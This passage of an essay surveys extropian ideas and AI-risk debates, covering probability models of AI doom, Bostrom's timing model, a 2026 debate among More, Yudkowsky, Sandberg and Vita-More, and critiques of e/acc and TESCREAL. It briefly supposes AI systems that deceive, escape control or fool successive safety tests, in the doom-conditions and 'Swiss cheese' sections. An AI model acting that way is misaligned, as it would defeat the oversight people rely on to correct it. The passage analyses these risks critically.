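which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Hanson pointed out in 1998 that an intelligence explosion of this kind assumes that making a mind 1% smarter never gets harder. In practice people usually make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky disagreed, and in *Singularity Analysis* he answered More and Hanson by working through how one particular self-improving program might develop.

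Criticizing the infinite curve is a weak objection to Vinge's view, however, since he replied that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

A slow transition is safer because people have time to notice and correct mistakes. But More's brakes affect how quickly machines gain power, not who has it in the end. People could still lose control in a surge if the economy gradually handed every important decision to machines over 30 years.

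### Multiplying eight conditions

More's 2023 essay also cited the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of conditions for AI doom. As Wood reports it, the AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (pursue goals of its own), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. If all eight must hold, and they are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply.

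| Probability of each condition | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

The method can still produce a high estimate of the risk. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance can nearly ignore the danger, but someone who finds each one very likely should put the chance of doom at almost half.

Krishnan's own *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* has a ninth condition, that the AI develops fast. He modelled his list on the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. He treated the conditions as independent, though he acknowledged that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1". He set aside the extreme cases, in which AI is so clever that people are like dust to it, and asked only about AI that is "smart enough".

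That leaves out the case Yudkowsky fears most, and the correlations make a great difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes truly intelligent. If it does, each of the other seven conditions has a 90% chance of holding, because a cleverer machine is better at acting, deceiving and escaping control. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Every condition is still 50% likely when considered alone, but the probability of all eight is now

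0.5 × 0.9⁷ = 24%

instead of 0.4%. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 50%.

It is also doubtful that all eight are necessary. Krishnan included uniqueness because rival AIs might keep each other in check, but he acknowledged the argument that they might coordinate instead. He included deception because people could switch off an AI if they saw its bad intentions, but this assumes that they would still be able to switch it off.

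Wood made a broader objection. AI could cause a catastrophe through a design flaw, a hacker, a situation its makers hadn't foreseen or an unexpected interaction with other AIs. Because any one of these routes might be enough, he wrote, their probabilities should be added, not multiplied. If four independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 34%.

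However, Wood also wrote that the outcome would come from adverse developments in "two or more" of his factors together, so some probabilities still have to be multiplied. If four independent factors each have a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is only about 5%. The two methods are compatible, because the total risk is roughly the sum over all the routes, and the risk from each route is the product of the probabilities of its conditions. Multiplying the conditions for only one route therefore underestimates the total.

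More agreed in part. He wrote that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying probabilities and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster without multiplying anything. He accepted that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, but thought multiplying was still mostly appropriate for the specific scenario where AI kills everyone. Even that scenario could come about in several ways, however, so multiplying is less appropriate there than he thought.

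### The cost of a ten-year delay

If AI could end ageing, delaying it would also kill people. Ageing causes roughly 100,000 deaths a day, so ten years' delay would cost

100,000 × 365 × 10 = 365 million lives

which is about 4.5% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If only those people count, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 4.5 percentage points. The figure drops to 4 points if the delayed AI would itself have a 10% chance of killing everyone, because some of the people who died waiting would have died anyway.

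Other assumptions change the answer much more.

| Who counts | Chance that AI would end ageing | Cut in extinction risk that justifies ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 100% | 4.5 points |
| People now alive | 50% | 2.2 points |
| People now alive | 10% | 0.45 points |
| The living and 100 billion future people | 100% | 0.34 points |
| The living and 1 trillion future people | 100% | 0.04 points |

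At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 100 billion people would be born in less than 800 years. So anyone who counts future people fully can prefer the delay without assuming that humanity will settle the galaxy. Counting the people born in even a few more centuries of ordinary human history reduces the acceptable risk more than tenfold.

More's surge also weakens the ageing argument, because the more his brakes limit how much AI speeds up research, the fewer deaths a delay adds. Suppose that human researchers would need 50 years to end ageing, and that AI makes the work five times faster, the most that the earlier formula allows if experiments and approvals take up a fifth of the time. With AI now, the cure takes ten years. If AI comes ten years later, researchers do ten years of the work without it and need eight more years with it, so the cure takes 18 years and the delay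 adds eight years of deaths. A delay of D years adds D(1 − 1/S) years of deaths, where S is how many times faster AI makes the research. If AI only doubles the speed, half of the 365 million deaths would happen even without the delay.

The argument also belongs to the person-centred side of extropianism, because 365 million deaths from ageing matter little to someone who cares only about the growth of intelligence.

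Damon Binder compared such risks in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could look like a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Bostrom's operation

Nick Bostrom reached much higher figures. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He counts 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence their risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy if

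(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years because ageing remained unsolved, x would have to be below 33%.

The 97% is so much higher than the 4.5 points above because Bostrom is comparing AI now with no AI ever. In his model, people who never get superintelligence lose the whole 1,400 years, but people who wait ten years mostly still get them, so his calculation is an argument against a permanent ban and not against a delay.

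Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after superintelligence, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. The risk from AI starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year as safety research progresses, with r = −ln(1 − g). The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. The results vary widely.

| AI risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
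|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

In the model, launching early is better if the risk from AI falls slowly, because waiting achieves little, and a short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast. The risk left at launch can still be high. If it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best plan in the model is to wait 9.4 years and then accept a 19% chance of killing everyone.

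Waiting becomes more attractive in the versions where Bostrom assumes people are averse to risk or gives less weight to distant years. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to test. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before using it fully. But he warns that a badly designed pause might push research underground or into the military, require a totalitarian system of control, or never end.

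As Bostrom says, the model counts only people alive now. In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasizes that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, he added that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it might form part of a correct view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't accept this defence. He holds Bostrom responsible for what he chooses to publish first and what he leaves for a future that may never come. Häggström also argues that most people wouldn't accept anything like these odds in return for a thousand-year life, because they care about more than their own years of well-being. He himself also cares about future generations. He wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the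 world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

Consent is also the weakest part of the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides about his own operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everybody, including people who would have refused. This should trouble More in particular, since he rejects coercion and a 19% chance of death is a great deal to impose on someone who said no. He could reply that a ban on superintelligence also imposes death on people who would have chosen the risk. Both sides can appeal to self-direction, so the principle doesn't settle who gets to decide.

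Two economic models from 2025 support more caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the acceptable level of extinction risk depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. If it adds little once people are rich, a planner will accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up economic growth. The case for taking a large risk therefore has to rest on longer or much better lives rather than on ordinary economic growth.

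*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models individual death and human extinction together. Each gives people a reason to care less about the distant future, so people who acknowledge a risk of extinction have less incentive to prevent it. Someone with a 1-in-40 risk of dying each year has a 29% chance of being alive in 50 years, compared with 96% at Bostrom's rate for a world without ageing.

This supports More's old claim that people who expect to live for centuries will take better care of their surroundings, and it gives extropians a reason to try to cure ageing before they build superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait. He calculates that if treatments cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI and be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years.

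A pause also works much better if everybody joins it. In the basic model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leading developer can pause for at most 12 months before a rival overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is still 29% even if it picks the best moment. If the competitors all pause, the chance is 6.7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. The third year leads to about 36.5 million deaths from ageing, or 0.45% of the people now alive, and lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points. On these numbers, the extra year prevents almost ten times as many deaths as it causes, even without counting future generations.

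The figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI and safety research advance, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. The timing of a pause also matters in an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where a developer has a 12-month lead and has promised to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling at every moment. If it paused immediately, it would need 35.5 months to learn enough to keep that promise, far longer than its lead. Starting the pause in month 13.5 works better and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 43 percentage points. These models support pausing late, as Bostrom does, but their strongest results depend on the kind of enforced agreement that More distrusts.

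### Four old acquaintances

On 9 January 2026, More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated online whether building AI means everyone dies. Mindplex, whose reviewer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that More stressed the danger of *not* using AI, since everybody is already dying of ageing. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), apparently a machine-written summary of the recording, gives more of the argument but is less reliable on the exact words.

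According to that summary, More found the disaster stories in Yudkowsky's book compelling as stories but not as proof. He asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people, and why some wouldn't settle for good enough results or make compromises. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals is no better for us than an AI with one if none of the thousand is friendly. He compared such an AI to Bill Gates, who wants many things but still won't give you a billion dollars.

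Yudkowsky's answer shows that variety alone doesn't make AIs kind, but not that none of them will care about people, which is the claim More questioned. Yudkowsky expects that none will because developers train today's AIs without understanding how they work, and so can't check whether an AI that behaves well now will still care about people when it is much smarter.

Sandberg took a position between the two. He recommended the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each layer of protection has holes but the next layer covers them. If four independent layers each miss one danger in ten, only one in 10,000 gets through. As with the eight conditions for doom, this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. An AI clever enough to fool one safety test may fool the rest, in which case four layers are hardly better than one. Even with independent layers, 1,000 dangerous events would give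 about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and thought the practical question was how many people could build.

When Vita-More asked about countries that ignore an agreement, Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of any country that broke it, with North Korea as his example. Mindplex reports that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. In More's view, only a global authoritarian regime could really stop AI, and such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. Sandberg took treaties seriously but noted that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than large uranium enrichment plants.

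They came closest to agreeing on making people smarter. In 1999 Yudkowsky had argued that uploading would come too late to save anyone. Now he had some hope for it, because many humans start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number at a time and watch what happened. Den Otter and More had preferred a similar order in 1999, with enhanced humans first.

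Vita-More wanted AI developers to give some weight to the preferences machines express, whether or not the machines are conscious. She also remarked on how little the four friends had converged, saying "We're all good people" but "We're not aligned," according to Mindplex.

Stellar Moments quotes Yudkowsky as saying that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". He was largely right. None of them wanted machines to replace humanity, and if More were convinced that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, he could hardly keep recommending it as a cure for ageing. But agreeing on the predictions wouldn't end every dispute. Suppose they all believed that a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction from 3% to 1%. Someone who counted only people alive today and was sure that AI would end ageing should oppose the delay, while someone who also counted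 the next 100 billion people should support it. They might also disagree about how much freedom to give up for that reduction in risk.

According to Stellar Moments, More also said that language models were running out of good training data, might not be the kind of AI that leads to superintelligence, and hadn't done anything truly novel. The last point may have been fair in January 2026, but it was out of date by October. That month, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a certain logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for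 3-SAT* (October 2026), after one of its Claude models had found the central algorithm with no human input. Many earlier results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the training data is unlikely to have contained a refutation.

These results are consistent with the surge, because the obstacles that More expects to slow progress are weakest in mathematics. A computer can check a proof without the laboratory, permit and volunteers needed to test a treatment for ageing.

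## Which later movements took up extropian ideas, and what do critics say?

Several later movements have some claim to extropian ancestry. One is effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a younger and louder group that since 2022 has wanted AI development to go as fast as possible. It shares Max More's support for continued AI development, his optimism, his distrust of regulators and his hopes for space. Another is the campaign to stop advanced AI, since Yudkowsky debated his early ideas on the extropians' mailing list.

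Some claims that a later movement took up extropian ideas are much better supported than others. There is good evidence when a later writer credits the extropians or was one. Similarity alone is weaker evidence, because two groups may have read the same books.

| Later movement | Link with the extropians | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association | Bostrom, its co-founder, argued with More on the list | Documents and shared people |
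| Yudkowsky's institute and the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning | Yudkowsky described his plans for AI on the list | Documents and shared people |
| Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future | Bostrom influenced both | Shared people, for part of it |
| Nick Land's accelerationism | Both looked beyond the human in the 1990s | Resemblance |
| e/acc | Similar aims, and some old extropians who joined later | Mostly resemblance |

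Later thinkers and movements took up different extropian ideas. Yudkowsky kept the idea of superintelligence but lost the optimism. Longtermists still want to settle space, but they often add up lives in a way More never did. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes the longtermist William MacAskill, who thinks that if future people are well enough off, a civilization twice as large is "twice as good". Effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism developed, plainly had sources other than extropianism, since Torres notes that it at first focused only on global poverty.

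James Hughes kept extropianism's support for technology but changed its politics. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) wants democratic movements to take control of AI and biotechnology from "tech elites", and he counts "libertarian accelerationism" among the dangers. The extropian Principles of the mid-1990s, by contrast, listed democracy among the things humanity was leaving behind.

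### Where e/acc came from

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the start of e/acc to May 2022, when someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Journalists later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computers before starting the AI hardware company Extropic.

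The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. The English philosopher Nick Land developed the idea at Warwick University in the 1990s, and wanted technology and capital to speed up until they left human beings behind. Evans (2025) calls this "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism", but the comparison is not evidence that Land got the idea from More. White supremacists who hope to hasten the collapse of society also use the word. *The No-Human Future* contrasts them with people who expect technology to bring something close to paradise, and e/acc belongs with the second group.

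In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord credit Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They mention neither More nor extropy. More published an essay about e/acc on 29 October 2024. In a summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several writers on the Singularity.

The name of Verdon's company doesn't prove direct descent, because he could have come up with the word independently, as several writers did with "extropy" or "extropic" before Bell. More may well be right about the roots, but the case for direct descent still depends mostly on how similar the two programmes are.

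| Subject | Extropian Principles | e/acc's founding text |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Good results come because people work for them | "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" |
| Markets | The free market in version 2.6, "an effective economic system" in 3.0 | Markets and competition do better than control from above |
| Expansion | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | New energy from beyond the solar system |
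| Source of direction | Each person's own values | The "will of the universe" |
| Bodies | People may leave biology behind | "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" |
| Individuals | No coercion, even for the "good of the whole" | No rule about coercing individuals |

The agreement in the first line is only apparent. Max More contrasted his optimism with faith, while Jezos and bayeslord want people to act but trust a process to determine where the action leads.

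On markets, e/acc is closer to the extropians of 1995 than to those of 1998. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* repeats Hayek's argument against central planning and adds a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the animals in a population leave one offspring each, half leave three, and the young take after their parents. The average is two. In the next generation, three quarters of the animals are the kind that leave three, so the average rises to 2.5. If every animal had left two, the average would have stayed at two.

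Variety helps selection, but only to increase whatever "fitness" measures. Selection also uses up variety. After enough generations, nearly every animal is the prolific kind and average fitness stops rising. A market can similarly end with one company, so someone who took the theorem seriously might want strong laws against monopoly.

### Asking the universe for directions

The largest difference is who decides where progress should go. Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter that absorbs energy can rearrange itself to absorb more. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a civilization organized by markets does it better still. They conclude that people should help that civilization grow.

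Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and long-standing extropian, has a friendlier version. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) compares the universe to a room that gets untidy slowly when empty and very quickly with a teenager in it, and human beings to the teenager.

The physics supports less than this. Jezos and bayeslord appeal to a family of results that includes the Crooks theorem, which in simple cases gives

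P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its own reversal. But the theorem doesn't say that a process producing more entropy is likelier than some *different* process. Burning a library would produce a great deal of entropy, and libraries stand for centuries because paper doesn't catch fire by itself. England's extension of such results to living things needs further assumptions, and Torres calls his theory "highly speculative".

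Even if the physics were right, the founding text would be inconsistent about which futures it favours. It describes them in one place as turning energy into "entropy" and in another as turning it into "utility". These are different things, since a forest fire produces plenty of entropy but no utility. Max More had avoided this kind of problem by calling extropy a metaphor.

Verdon's practical goal has a similar fault. Torres says Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. A country that replaced its LED lights with incandescent bulbs would move up the scale by using more energy. Max More would call that waste, because he celebrates economies that produce more from less.

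As Torres points out, a tendency in nature also isn't a reason to help it along. A reader's comment under the founding text made the point better by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. Max More had made a milder form of the mistake in the 1990s, when he argued that going beyond humanity was natural. By 2024 he was criticizing the instruction to follow the universe's will.

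He still concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong", but proposed replacing it with "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which judges acceleration by its effect on life extension. This gives acceleration a purpose that people can check by measuring whether they live longer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different amendment, "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people have to choose that direction because maximizing profit won't lead them to it. His view is closer than e/acc to More's principle of Self-Direction, though Buterin was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, not developing the Principles.

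### No allegiance to biology

The founding text of effective accelerationism (e/acc) distinguishes it from transhumanism by denying any special loyalty to biological life. More and Torres, who agree on little else, both object to this distinction. More's summary mentions "errors in e/acc's contrast with transhumanism", and Torres points out that most transhumanists have no such loyalty either. The extropians were discussing how to move minds into computers 30 years before the e/acc text appeared.

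Someone can care a great deal about persons and be indifferent to biology, as a surgeon is to bone when replacing a hip. If silicon replaces a man's neurons one at a time and he goes on living his life, perhaps nobody has died. If a machine kills him and thinks better than he did, silicon has also replaced biology, but a person has died. The remark about substrates doesn't distinguish these cases, whereas More's ban on coercion does.

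Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies", machines without consciousness, because conscious minds will have a thermodynamic advantage. They offer no evidence for this, and without such an advantage the civilization they envision could fill the galaxy without anyone enjoying it. Even if they are right, a universe with conscious beings need not include anyone now alive.

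They also argue that humans would never have appeared if every earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks". But a fork can add a new branch without killing off the old one. They compare concern for the human form to the belief that the Earth is the centre of everything. That belief was a mistake about astronomy, but a person who doesn't want to be replaced by a machine isn't making a factual mistake.

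Elsewhere, Verdon has been warmer towards people. Torres quotes him and his colleagues as hoping to "increase human flourishing" and to take humanity beyond the Earth, and Andreessen insists that the machines work for us. So e/acc isn't a plan to get rid of people, but its founding text assumes that growth won't conflict with their interests and offers them no other protection if it does.

### Prisco's mind children

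In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Prisco recalled that his mind "went on fire" when he found extropy in the 1990s, and wrote that e/acc gave him similar vibes. He thought e/acc was about everything the extropian lists used to discuss, not only AI. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, he recalls meeting More through the mailing list in the late 1990s. His account of e/acc shows that an extropian could feel at home in the movement, but not that extropians started it.

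The following year he described e/acc as extropianism adapted to this decade, but asked for a version "with a human face". He found the force that Land saw driving history too indifferent to suffering. He argued that people are part of the universe, so its will can't ignore theirs completely. That doesn't follow, since something can be part of the universe without having any say in its course, but it shows that he wants human wishes to count. He immediately limited the concession by adding that "our cosmic destiny and duty comes before other things", a kind of duty that More's Principles don't contain.

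Prisco expects new forms of digital life to outgrow us and spread through the stars. He calls them "mind children", the title of Moravec's book, and believes they will take us with them because future AIs will probably include parts copied from human minds. Brain implants might record enough to build a statistical model of a person's inner language, a sort of private chatbot that has captured their "essence".

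More's theory of identity makes this less comforting. A model could predict a woman's next thought very well without being her, and a copied part of her could survive inside a much larger mind with almost no influence on it. Prisco also thinks the idea of controlling superintelligence in the long run is ridiculous, so the machines would decide whether to take anyone along.

After watching More and Yudkowsky's debate in January 2026, he went further, writing in Mindplex that "the future belongs to AGI and ASI", meaning human-level AI and superintelligence, and that individuals and societies need to make peace with this. He thinks people should get used to seeing AIs as conscious persons and treat them as part of humanity. He hopes for peaceful coexistence, and if AIs are conscious, treating them well is only decent. But if "humanity" includes machines, it can survive the death of every human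 being, whereas More's wish to *become* something better requires people to survive the change.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Torres group extropianism with six other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism began in Russia with hopes of settling space and raising the dead by scientific means. Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes it. They argue that the race to build human-level AI has its moral roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice survive among the people now trying to build it.

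Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and American states forcibly sterilized tens of thousands of people in the name of eugenics. One link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In *True Transhumanism, Part 1* (October 2023), More accepts that Huxley used the word earlier but says he himself coined its modern sense independently. If so, More's use of the word does not descend from Huxley's.

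The evidence about attitudes is better. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist message he had sent to the extropian list in the 1990s. Hughes included "neo-Nazi transhumanism" in his early survey of the movement's politics, but treated it as separate from the extropians. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, *Extropy*'s readers were asked in its first issue whether they wanted to be an Übermensch.

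None of this makes the Principles eugenic, because eugenicists try to improve the population by deciding who gets born, while More asks living people to improve themselves and forbids anyone to force them. The charge has more force against his ranking of goods. Every version of the Principles puts intelligence first, and More never made it clear that more intelligent beings don't count for more than less intelligent ones, an assurance that people whom eugenicists called feeble-minded had reason to want.

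Torres also charges that the whole family of movements is ready to see humanity replaced. On a map five feet wide, Torres places e/acc and longtermism about an inch apart, with the study of AI's present harms three feet away, because e/acc and longtermism both look forward to posthumans spreading through space. This grouping is accurate in broad terms, but it also puts people who think AI will kill everyone next to people who think the danger is close to zero.

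In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan argues that someone who accepts one of the seven ideas doesn't necessarily accept the rest. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual premises, for example that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should settle the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would rightly find it remarkable that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting, free speech and equal laws, even though they are separate parties. Globaia gives a similar caution in its guide to the paper, adding that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

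Brennan's own definition of extropianism, in which extropians want to "create or become" posthuman minds, shows how easily distinctions get lost. It obscures a disagreement between Max More, who wanted to become a posthuman mind, and Hans Moravec, who was content to create such minds and be left behind.

Brennan also attacks Torres's call for slowing or stopping technological innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan answers that half of all children once died before they were 15, whereas 96% now survive to that age. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants growth to stop, but it doesn't address the question of what growth is for.

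### Growth as an ideal

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, criticizes the futures that technology billionaires promise. He thinks they are mostly impossible, for physical reasons much like the ones that rule out endless growth in energy use. He also thinks they are bad ideals because they reduce political and human problems to technical ones, suit companies that need to keep growing, and offer an escape from every limit, including death.

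The first part of this criticism counts against the idea of "advancing without end", whoever holds it. The second part fits Verdon better than More, because no amount of energy would be enough to complete a goal like Verdon's. More at least came to ask for growth "in healthy directions", though still "without bound", and he never came to approve of contentment. Becker could reasonably say that a philosophy that sets no limit on growth will always suit people who want to sell more.

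More has mostly answered other critics. In 2023 he began a series on what transhumanism isn't, denying that it promises paradise, that its aim is "a machine god to rule us" or that it is posthumanism. Verdon, by contrast, calls himself a post-humanist in the founding text. More followed this in September 2024 with "The Voice of the Void", placing its target at "The Far End of the Human-Hating Spectrum" in the subtitle. He plainly regards hatred of humanity as the opposite of his own view. In September 2025 he published "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", against the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty.

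The definition More said he preferred in 2023 still includes the "acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. That idea, which Goertzel had read as a programme for making humanity obsolete, now comes second, after a sentence about improving the human condition. More considers it his job "more than anyone else's" to correct misunderstandings of transhumanism. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls his attempt to fix its meaning futile, because other transhumanists have become more influential. His authority on what the Principles meant doesn't extend to the views of everyone who has adopted parts of them.

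All of this assumes that the ideas influence what people do. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White calls effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. If White is right, companies would be racing to build AI even if nobody had read More, and the ideas whose history Gebru and Torres traced are an excuse for the race rather than its cause. Yudkowsky's case is hard to square with White's view, because his beliefs led him first to try to build a superintelligence and then to demand a ban, and neither was an obvious way to make money.

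Torres has continued to apply the TESCREAL label widely. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) describes the publicity around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, as an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks". *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) reports that Torres is founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hopes to influence the young progressives elected to Congress in November. Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the race to build superhuman AI, although the institute would presumably count Yudkowsky among its opponents.
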